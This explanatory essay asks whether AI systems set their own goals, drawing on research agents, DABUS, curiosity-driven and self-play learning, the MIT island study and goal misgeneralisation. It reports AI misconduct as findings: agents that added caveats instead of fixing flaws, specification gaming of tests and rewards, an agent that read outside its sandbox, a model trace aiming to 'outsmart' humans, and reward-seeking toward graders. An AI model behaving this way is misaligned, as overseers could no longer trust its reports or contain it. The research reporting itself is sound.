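*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test of the middle of the cycle with stronger agents. A team led from Princeton University asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published any, and the people who judged the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions.

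The authors firmly rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the authors, but soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their own AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of changing the research.

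So these agents could come up with ideas and detect weaknesses, but did not act well on the weaknesses they found. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The team's leaders are also well-known sceptics of rapid AI self-improvement and acknowledge that this may have biased them. They disagreed with some co-authors about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early choices.

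### Erdős problems

In mathematics, people have often posed the question long before a machine works on it. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists online. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities ran an agent based on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that the list gave as open, and reported the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026).

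The agent checked its own attempts and discarded most of them, and mathematicians graded 200 of the rest. They found that 137 were wrong and 50 were correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have intended, such as one that made it trivial. That left 13 worthwhile answers. For eight of these, somebody had already published a solution, and the other five seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

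Machines have since solved much harder problems. Still, the 50 correct but worthless answers show that to judge a result, someone has to know what the question was for as well as check the logic. Here that took mathematicians familiar with Erdős's interests, and it took a literature search to find out what was new. People also chose the roughly 4,000 problems behind OpenAI's October manuscripts.

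### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories replace more human labour than any of these systems because their robots also do the physical work. But in the Berkeley battery laboratory, people still chose the problem and set the test for success.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a much larger search, for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots prepared more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, and the model used the results of each round to design the next. The best mixture cut the cost of the test protein by 40% compared with the previous record. The protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture had produced.

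The model could improve so many mixtures without help because people had decided before the search began to judge the results by a number, the cost of the protein. Cheaper protein is better, other things being equal, so nobody had to look at 36,000 results and decide which were interesting. A laboratory that chose its own problems would first have to decide what was worth measuring.

### Thaler's machines

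A patent application has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has used this requirement to argue in courts around the world that his machine invents on its own.

His basic design, which he patented in the 1990s, has two neural networks. A neural network turns an input x into an output by means of a large set of numbers, its weights w. Thaler trains the first network on examples, such as designs of a certain kind, until it can reproduce them. He then disturbs the weights with random noise ε, so that the output becomes

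y = f(x; w + ε)

The network returns the designs it has learned when there is very little noise, and produces nonsense when there is a great deal. In between, it produces variations that were not among the examples but still follow most of their patterns. The second network gives each output a score g(y) and keeps the ones that score well. Many of the recent results in mathematics came from the same procedure of generating and checking, on a far larger scale.

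In DABUS, Thaler's later system, many small networks each store a concept, and the system joins them into chains that represent more complicated ideas. It strengthens chains that lead to consequences it has learned to treat as good and lets others weaken. Thaler compares this to feeling, and the name stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", but whether DABUS feels anything is irrelevant to whether it invented anything.

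Thaler credits DABUS with two inventions. One is a food container whose wall has a fractal shape, with bumps on bumps, so that containers lock together and are easy to grip. The other is a lamp that flashes in an unusual rhythm to attract attention in an emergency. According to Thaler's applications, nobody built DABUS to solve these problems or trained it on data chosen for them, and the machine recognised that the ideas were new and important before any person did. If that is accurate, DABUS supplied the problem, the idea and the first judgement, which is more than any of the research systems above did. Thaler decided to use the ideas and applied for patents.

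### Conception

US patent law treats conception as the decisive step in inventing. Courts define it as the "formation in the mind of the inventor" of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who only builds or tests the invention on the inventor's instructions is not an inventor, however difficult the work.

A case about the drug AZT shows how strict the division is. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome thought of using AZT against HIV but couldn't test it on the live virus in human cells. They sent samples to the National Institutes of Health, whose scientists found that it worked. In 1994 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that the company's scientists were the only inventors for five of the six patents in dispute. They had a definite idea of the treatment before the tests, and the law didn't require them to know that it would work.

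By that rule, neither a robot that prepares 36,000 mixtures nor an agent that runs an experiment someone else designed invents anything. The rule is harder to apply when a machine produces the complete idea. A person who reads it on a screen then has a definite idea in mind, but so does anyone who learns of an invention from someone else, and the law does not treat learning of an invention as conceiving it.

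### What the courts decided

In July 2021, South Africa granted Thaler a patent that named DABUS as the inventor. The country's patent office checks that the paperwork is complete but does not examine the invention, so no official there assessed what the machine had done.

Courts elsewhere refused to let Thaler name DABUS as the inventor. In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human, because the Patent Act calls the inventor an "individual". The court expressly avoided considering the nature of invention. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023, based on the wording of the Patents Act 1977. It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning the machine entitled him to the patents. The judges noted that the case might well have gone differently if he had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

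In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that only a person can be an inventor, but it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused his AI system, DABUS, to generate the invention. A year later, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court refused to register DABUS as the inventor but allowed Thaler to register himself. In both countries, a person can qualify as an inventor without forming the whole idea unaided.

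In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI, using a test courts had developed for joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. The joint inventor test now applies only when more than one person is involved. If a single person used AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention.

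These decisions settle whose name can go on a patent, but not whether DABUS invented the container and the lamp. The UK and US courts relied on the wording of statutes and would have reached the same conclusions even if Thaler's account were entirely true. The German court came closest to the factual question when it observed that no known system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. No human inventor could meet that standard either, since every engineer has learned from other people.

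Patent records are therefore a poor guide to how much machines invent. US law does not allow a patent on an invention that no person conceived, so a company whose model has produced a valuable drug has a strong reason to find and emphasise a human contribution. Thaler had the opposite incentive, because he wanted to establish that a machine could be an inventor.

No court tested DABUS the way Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist. To check Thaler's account, outsiders would need to see what he trained the system on, how many ideas it produced, and whether he picked the container and the lamp from a long list of failures. They would also need to know where the second network got its standard for judging ideas. If Thaler trained that network on consequences he considered good, DABUS may have found the problem and the solution by itself, but it was selecting ideas by his standard.

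## Machines built to choose their own goals

Thaler has not shown what standard DABUS uses to rank its ideas. Since the early 1990s, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have been building machines that pick their own problems, and they publish the rules the machines use to rank those problems. Many of these researchers take small children as a model, because children learn to crawl, stack blocks and ask questions without anyone assigning these tasks.

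Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") generates, selects and practises its own goals. The survey defines a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates where a block should end up. R is a function that measures whether the agent has got there. If φ(s) is the block's position in situation s, and ε is a small tolerance, then

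R(s) = 1 if the distance between φ(s) and z is less than ε, and 0 otherwise

A robot with z but no R could aim at the spot and would never learn from the attempt, because it couldn't tell success from failure. Descriptions can also be pictures or sentences, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", which need a more complex R.

Besides a way to represent goals and a test of success, the agent needs a set of possible goals, a rule for choosing among them, and a policy, which turns the current situation and goal into an action. The survey counts a machine as autotelic if it chooses its goals itself, even when engineers have supplied the possible goals and the tests.

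### The autotelic loop

The agent repeats these steps:

1. It observes its situation.
2. It chooses a goal.
3. It acts for a while, using its policy for that goal, and stores what happened.
4. It takes a batch of past experience from memory and relabels some of it with other goals.
5. It scores the batch with the test of success for each goal.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that scored well become more likely.
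7. A more advanced agent also updates its goal descriptions, its tests and its rule for choosing.

The relabelling in step 4 greatly reduces the amount of practice needed. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to the left corner of a table but pushes it to the right edge instead. The attempt scores 0 for the left corner, but the robot can still learn from it as a successful example of reaching the right edge.

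Few of the systems in the survey carry out step 7 in full. In most, engineers defined the goal descriptions, the tests or both. The agents also mostly chose among outcomes that engineers had listed or that the agents had already seen. IMAGINE was an exception because it recombined phrases from goals it knew. If such an agent knows "push the red block" and "lift the blue ball", it could set itself the goal of lifting the red block.

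### Curiosity and the noisy television

The choice in step 2 requires some measure of which goals are worth pursuing. Most of these measures are forms of intrinsic motivation, a signal that rewards a machine for learning, novelty or surprise, whatever outside task it has. The simplest kind involves no explicit goals. The agent keeps a model of the world, θ, which predicts what will follow if it takes action a in situation s. Its reward is the size of the prediction error:

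r = ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖

where s′ is what actually followed and the bars stand for the distance between the two. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. Where the predictions are bad, there should be something to learn, and once the agent has learned it, the reward fades and the agent moves on. It can work remarkably well. An agent in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game without any reward for doing so.

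This becomes a problem if the agent finds a television showing static. The next frame is unpredictable, so the error never falls and the agent can keep collecting the reward by watching forever. The 2018 study tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the maze's reward.

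*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) had already proposed a partial remedy, measuring the error only in features of the scene that bear on the agent's own actions. That should make an agent ignore static it can't affect. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the remedy fails when the agent has a remote control, because changing the channel is one of its actions.

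Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself:

r = (error before learning from this experience) − (error after)

For static this is zero on average. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several such signals in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed fresh static at every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how well each agent predicted the fixed pictures (a lower error is better):

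| What the agent received a reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated floor | 1.86 |

The agent that sought prediction error spent almost all its time in the static and learned almost nothing. Rewarding the fall in error worked much better, but still not as well as moving at random, because a single update gives a very noisy estimate of how much there is left to learn. Bhaskara and Wang's method, in the last row, trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain however long the agent studies a cell. Even the best possible prediction of the static is off by about 7.07 on their scale. An agent rewarded for its raw error keeps receiving about 7.07 at every step there, while one rewarded only for the excess over 7.07 soon receives almost nothing and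 leaves. The test used a toy world without obstacles, where random movement does unusually well.

### Learning progress

An autotelic agent can apply the same idea to goals. In place of prediction error it tracks its competence C, the share of recent attempts at a goal that succeeded, and calculates its learning progress:

LP = C now − C some attempts ago

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, turn this into a rule for choosing among N kinds of goal. The probability of practising kind i is

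p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / (|LP(1)| + … + |LP(N)|)

where ε now stands for the share of choices that the agent makes at random. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that a robot has three kinds of goal:

| Goal | Success before | Success now | Learning progress | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 9.7% |
| Push a cube | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 83.6% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

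The three values of learning progress add up to 0.26. Pushing therefore gets 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 0.25/0.26, or about 83.6%. The robot largely ignores what it has already mastered and what it can't do at all. The random share makes it retry the third goal now and then, in case it has become possible. Because the formula uses the absolute value of LP, the robot also practices skills that are getting worse.

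Picking goals of medium difficulty would be simpler than tracking learning progress, but it can select goals that teach the machine nothing. If a coin toss decides whether an attempt succeeds, the success rate stays at 50%, so the goal looks ideal under this rule even though learning progress is close to zero.

CURIOUS controlled a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. It learned to move the gripper to a point, then to push a cube, then to pick one up and place it, and finally to stack the two, an order nobody had programmed. When the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube, CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose its goals at random. Its advantage also grew as the researchers added cubes it couldn't reach. The researchers sum up their instruction to the agent as "do whatever you want, but be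 curious", although they had defined the kinds of goal by hand.

### Novelty search and POET

A different tradition, which grew out of simulated evolution, rewards behaviour for being unlike anything that came before. In novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley set out most fully in 2011, the score of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far:

novelty(x) = (d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, x_k)) / k

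Their best-known test was a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Programs that evolved to get as near as possible to the exit ended up in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs reached the exit. When programs were scored only on novelty, 39 of 40 runs reached it. A robot that keeps ending up in new places must eventually leave the dead ends, even though this first takes it further from the exit.

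Seeking novelty works in a maze because the number of places to end up is limited. In a larger space, most new behaviours are useless, and somebody has to decide what counts as a difference. Novelty can also mislead an agent in the same way as surprise. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent that sought out rarely visited cells finished with an error of 5.59 because it ignored whether it could learn anything from them.

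*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to the problems themselves. The program starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It makes small random changes to the obstacle courses, keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a walker on each. It also periodically tries walkers on one another's courses, because a walker that has learned to cope with stumps may be a better starting point for a course with gaps than one that has been practising on gaps all along. In this way POET solved courses that direct training could not.

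*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original POET still struggled to balance creativity against optimisation. The original was also limited because its designers had fixed the features a course could have. Once the walkers could cope with every combination of those features, there would be no new challenges left to invent.

### What makes a system open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that shows what such a ceiling takes away. A system produces a series of things, which might be designs, proofs or obstacle courses. An observer studies the first t of them and then tries to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

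- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, the system always goes on to produce something less predictable, but studying more of its past always helps an observer predict what comes next. A television showing static lacks novelty, because once the observer knows that every pixel is random, nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

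Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows all about aircraft. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a virtual world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring unexpected skills for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

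Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended:

1. A superhuman AI would do better than any person at a wide range of tasks, including discovery.
2. Discovery means continually producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from.
3. A fixed collection of data can't support this for ever, because an observer who had fully learned the collection would find nothing new in what a model drew from it.
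4. So a superhuman AI has to generate new experience, test its ideas against evidence and choose what to learn from next.

They concluded in 2024 that language models were not open-ended because they learned from fixed data. That conclusion applies less well to today's models, which also learn from their own checked attempts and have proved new theorems. Learning from their own attempts fits the fourth step, which requires new experience.

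However, the argument does not establish that a superhuman AI must choose its own problems. People chose the questions behind OpenAI's October proofs, yet the proofs were new to mathematicians, who are learning from them. The definition doesn't mention goals, and Hughes and colleagues intend it to cover biological evolution, which has produced novelty for billions of years without a goal. A machine can keep its experience fresh by choosing its own goals, but a supply of hard problems from people may also work. People might run out of suitable problems if machines became much more capable, but that is a different argument from the one about fixed data.

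### Language models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. If the program doubles a number and adds one, and the output is 11, the model has to find the input, 5. In other puzzles it has to find the output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The computer checks the answers by running the code, so no person has to mark them.

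The model receives a reward for correct solutions and another for good puzzles. If s is the share of attempts at a puzzle that succeed, the reward for setting it is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the model attempts each puzzle eight times, a puzzle it solves once scores 0.875, one it solves seven times scores 0.125, and one it always or never solves scores zero. The rule therefore favours the hardest puzzles that the model can occasionally solve.

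Zhao and colleagues started the training with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on questions chosen by people. The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

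In a separate comparison, the full method raised a model's score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the team trained the model only to solve puzzles, and left its ability to set them as it was, it still reached 45.4. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came without training the model to choose what to practise.

One version of the system, built on Meta's Llama model, generated reasoning that gave the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single strange passage is poor evidence that a model has acquired that aim, but Zhao and colleagues took it as a reason for people to keep overseeing such systems.

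Later work has found that such training is hard to sustain. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, review systems that improved for a few rounds and then stalled or got worse. Some had drifted towards trivial puzzles such as f(x) = x. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes problems that look varied but keep exercising the same skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports a finding that long runs level off because the part that writes the problems learns to game its reward. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), such training normally collapses unless the new training data is filtered and the reward is tied to reality.

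Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to using one model to set the puzzles, solve them and often mark the solutions. That model can't add information it never had, but it can make better use of what it has. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and set itself the hard problem of recovering them from the product, so that it knows an answer it could not yet have worked out. To keep the model improving, Liu and colleagues recommend passing the solver's improvements on to the parts that set and mark the problems, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having it seek new information from outside.

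All this works best where a computer can check the answer. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) proposes training a problem-setter, a solver and a judge together on research questions without checkable answers. But a judge can reward only what it can recognise as good. In November, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) still listed creative writing and scientific discovery among the tasks such systems struggle with.

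### What models choose when they are free to choose

Absolute Zero's model could set only three types of puzzle. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a model much more freedom. They let Qwen3-4B, a small language model, run code, read and write files, and keep notes from one run to the next. At the start of each run, it wrote itself a task, unless a user had provided one, and then tried to carry it out. They prompted it to be curious and explore its surroundings.

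Left to itself, the agent built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and the agent solved them well. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one again. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading them. When a user asked for more original tasks, it came up with some in the next run, but it didn't write the request down, so the effect soon wore off. Nachkov and colleagues point out that nobody had trained the model to think of tasks, and they expect that training would help.

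Larger models have weaknesses too. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose a potion, guessed the recipe, and found out whether the guess was right. After the last round, players took a surprise test on all the potions.

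People spread their choices fairly evenly. They brewed correctly 40% of the time while learning and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while learning but then dropped sharply in the test, because they had tended to find a working recipe and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything, though its choices were still less varied than people's. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices only modestly.

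Repeating a known recipe is a sensible way to make as many successful potions as possible. Nobody had told the models or the people that the aim was to learn, but the people explored anyway. All five models came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently. In both studies the researchers prompted the models to pick a task, whereas *Is this machine playing?* (2026) looks at whether an agent takes up activities of its own without such a prompt.

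### Who wrote the signal

In all the training systems above, people wrote the signal that ranks the goals. CURIOUS ranks them by learning progress, novelty search ranks behaviour by how much it differs from earlier behaviour, and Absolute Zero ranks puzzles by how often its own model fails. Nachkov and colleagues used no such formula, but they prompted their agent to be curious. A critic can therefore say that these machines choose their problems and intermediate goals, but that their ultimate goal, if they have one, came from people.

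How the robot with three goals divides its practice depends heavily on the signal. Suppose an engineer replaces learning progress in the formula with the current failure rate, which is 0.04 for reaching, 0.45 for pushing and 1 for the cube that is out of reach. The robot would spend about 60% of its practice on the impossible goal and 31% on pushing. Its body, goals and history would be the same, and it would have no basis for rejecting the change.

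An engineer could let the machine learn its own rule for choosing, by trying several and keeping the one that works best. But a person will have written the measure of what works best. Nachkov and colleagues accept that this applies to their own agent, writing that "there is no absolute open-endedness" because an agent's goals always depend on its design or its prompt, even if the prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximise its long-term creative impact.

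The usual reply is that people's drives also came from outside, through evolution. Colas and colleagues note that children's exploration isn't aimed at any particular future task, but that the drive behind it comes from evolution, which favoured whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. No child chose to find new things interesting or easy ones boring. If a machine can't have goals of its own because its ranking signal came from outside, then neither can a person.

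This reply defeats the objection in its simplest form, since everyone's first standards come from somewhere else. But people still differ from these machines in that they can recognise a drive that evolution gave them and decide against it, as someone does by taking a vow of celibacy. CURIOUS can represent the goal of putting a cube in a certain place, but it can't represent its own rule for choosing goals, so it can't consider whether learning progress is worth having. Full autonomy includes the ability to reject the standard one started with, and none of these systems was built to have that ability.

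Even without that ability, a machine could take up goals its makers never thought of. CURIOUS practises whatever is changing fastest, and its makers knew what it would practise only because they had listed the possibilities. A robot that followed the same rule but could describe new goals for itself might switch from stacking cubes to picking locks simply because it was improving faster at picking locks.

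## Goals that appear without anyone specifying them

The robot that took up lock-picking would still be following a rule its makers wrote for choosing goals. Goals can also appear without such a rule. People may leave a capable model without a task and let it find something to do, or training may give a model a goal its developers did not intend.

### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* describes what happened when a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave an ordinary coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island, with no score and no way to win. The agent, called Eko, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic. The island had platforms of different heights, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received the position and shape of every object as text, and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place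 or throw things. New cubes appeared if the rock landed hard enough.

Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for thirty hours each. The opening message was "Begin". Every hour, a program cleared each agent's conversation and reset the island. The agent kept its files, including a log of events and notes on what it had learned, and read them at the start of the next hour.

Most of the agents built towers and climbed, and eight reached the top of the Spire. One spelled its name in cubes, mounted the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. When it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. Another agent never got onto a platform, but drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. Its drawings included a butterfly, an hourglass, and a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor.

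The team looked for four signs that philosophers and biologists associate with play:

- Eko made up rules it didn't need. One agent put eight cubes around a monument and hopped from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- It returned to old activities in new forms. The same agent went from throwing and catching one block to juggling several objects.
- It used objects for make-believe. One agent laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood on it as the hour hand.
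- It pursued activities for their own sake, and changed or dropped its goals along the way.

A juggling record illustrates the last sign. One agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program counted fifty rounds without a drop in 2.4 seconds. But a block thrown that hard takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it, which was specification gaming of the agent's own test. The agent noticed, cancelled the record and tried again with proper waiting times, managing ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

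Nobody had asked for the record or would have checked it. That fits the team's view that the agent juggled for its own sake, but it also fits a habit of finding bugs, which people train coding assistants to do. The team makes no claim about whether Eko enjoys anything.

### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each agent a series of goals, with an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They compared the thirteen agents with thirteen newcomers whose memory files contained only the initial instructions. Both groups used the same model, so any consistent difference between them had to come from the memory files.

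| Result | After thirty hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | More than half |

The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. Two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

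To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent can build more only by throwing the rock to make new cubes. Without the notes about this, one agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed the same.

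Deleting a note could also help. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this false note. The agent that drew figures had recorded as "verified" that a jump raised it by only about two centimetres, and had told itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a platform, even in the later tests, although the other agents climbed by jumping.

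Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground, which the island's designers did not know was possible. One agent had expected such a throw to reach a height of about 26, and it reached 32. The agent guessed that the block inherits some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should not go as high as one made while standing, which had reached 19.55. The agent tried it, and the block reached 16.27.

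The island's code shows that the guess was right. For a throw straight up, the block's starting speed is

v(block) = s + 6 + 0.35 × v(body)

where s is the chosen throwing speed, up to 10 metres per second, and v(body) is the speed at which the thrower is rising. At full strength, a block leaves a standing thrower at 16 metres per second. If the thrower is rising at 10 metres per second, the block leaves at 19.5, and if the thrower is falling at 10, it leaves at 12.5.

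The designers had not asked for the last term in this formula. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added it when it turned their description of the island into code. So one AI system discovered a fact that another had put there, though the researchers could have found it by reading the code. When they deleted the technique from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

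### How much people had supplied

Nobody told the agents to go bowling, but one of the files they read every hour described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The agents might simply have been acting out the character in the file.

The MIT team tested this with five more agents that had no such file. These agents' standing instructions covered little more than where to find their files and how to reach the island. They took up about the same range of activities, so the description of Eko can't be the main explanation.

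Other parts of the set-up may still have mattered. The five agents kept the program that prompted them to keep going and the templates for their memory files. Under one template, agents are supposed to record techniques and label each claim, for example as "verified" or "hypothesis", with a note of what would refute it. Reading this every hour gives an agent some encouragement to run experiments, even if nobody tells it to.

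The agents also needed help to stay active. In long sessions they slowed down after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the team cleared their conversations every hour. Some agents still rested. After building a monument shaped like a spiral galaxy, one wrote that it was resting on the edge, and answered several requests to continue with a single full stop. A language model produces nothing until a program calls it, so some loop is unavoidable, but this one prompted the agents for more activity each time. Without those prompts, they might have done much less.

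Other models did much less even with the loop. The team ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the same description of Eko and the same island. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent laid a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time on their files or resting than the Claude agents did. The instructions alone don't produce this behaviour, so something in Claude, or in the coding software around it, must contribute a great deal.

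Part of that contribution must be human writing, which often mentions bowling, memorials and constellations. The MIT team argue that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that they used later. This is a good argument about the techniques but a less convincing one about the goals, since nearly everything the agents chose to do is something people do for fun.

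In early trials, some agents explored beyond the island, reading the code that defined it or coming across other agents' runs and interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The team then restricted each agent to its own island and files.

### Agents with nothing but a notebook

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten rounds per run. The agents could only keep notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. In their instructions, Szeider told them that they were designed for continuous exploration, had no task and could do what they wanted.

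GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, gave themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent chose to study ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired a method for finding short routes. It proposed a version of the method in which the ants also leave warning scents, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It had no way to run the program, so it traced through the steps and found four bugs.

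In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions, mostly about its own nature. Other agents ran experiments on themselves. One, based on Google's Gemini, incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next round.

All the models had the same instructions, so the differences between them probably came from training. Their consistency across runs is less impressive because Szeider set them to choose their words with little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike. Even so, xAI's Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs. Szeider thinks what the agents wrote about themselves most plausibly came from training on human text. None of them asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended, though they had little opportunity to do so in ten rounds with a notebook.

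In both studies the machines chose their problems, intermediate goals and means. It isn't clear that they had an ultimate goal. If they did, the best candidate is to keep exploring, which people had suggested to most of them.

### When training instils the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. In the best-known example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as producing the right outputs for the wrong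 reasons.

Training did not correct the agent's goal because seeking the coin and seeking the right-hand end earned the same score. Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, each worth one point, and the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent with either goal would score 1,000. If the coin were elsewhere in 50 of those levels, and the agent seeking the right-hand end missed it every time, that agent would score 950 and training would begin to push it towards coins.

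The reward function correctly rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, so this was not specification gaming. The agent could still get over the obstacles on its way to the wrong place, which is why researchers say it learned a different goal and did not just fail to learn.

The agent learned to pursue a goal, running to the right, that nobody specified and that it didn't choose. It chose only the means, such as when to jump. Two goals worked equally well in the training levels, and the agent happened to learn the wrong one.

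### Models that side with their grader

A language model can learn a much more general substitute for the intended goal. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and the model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the model does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that.

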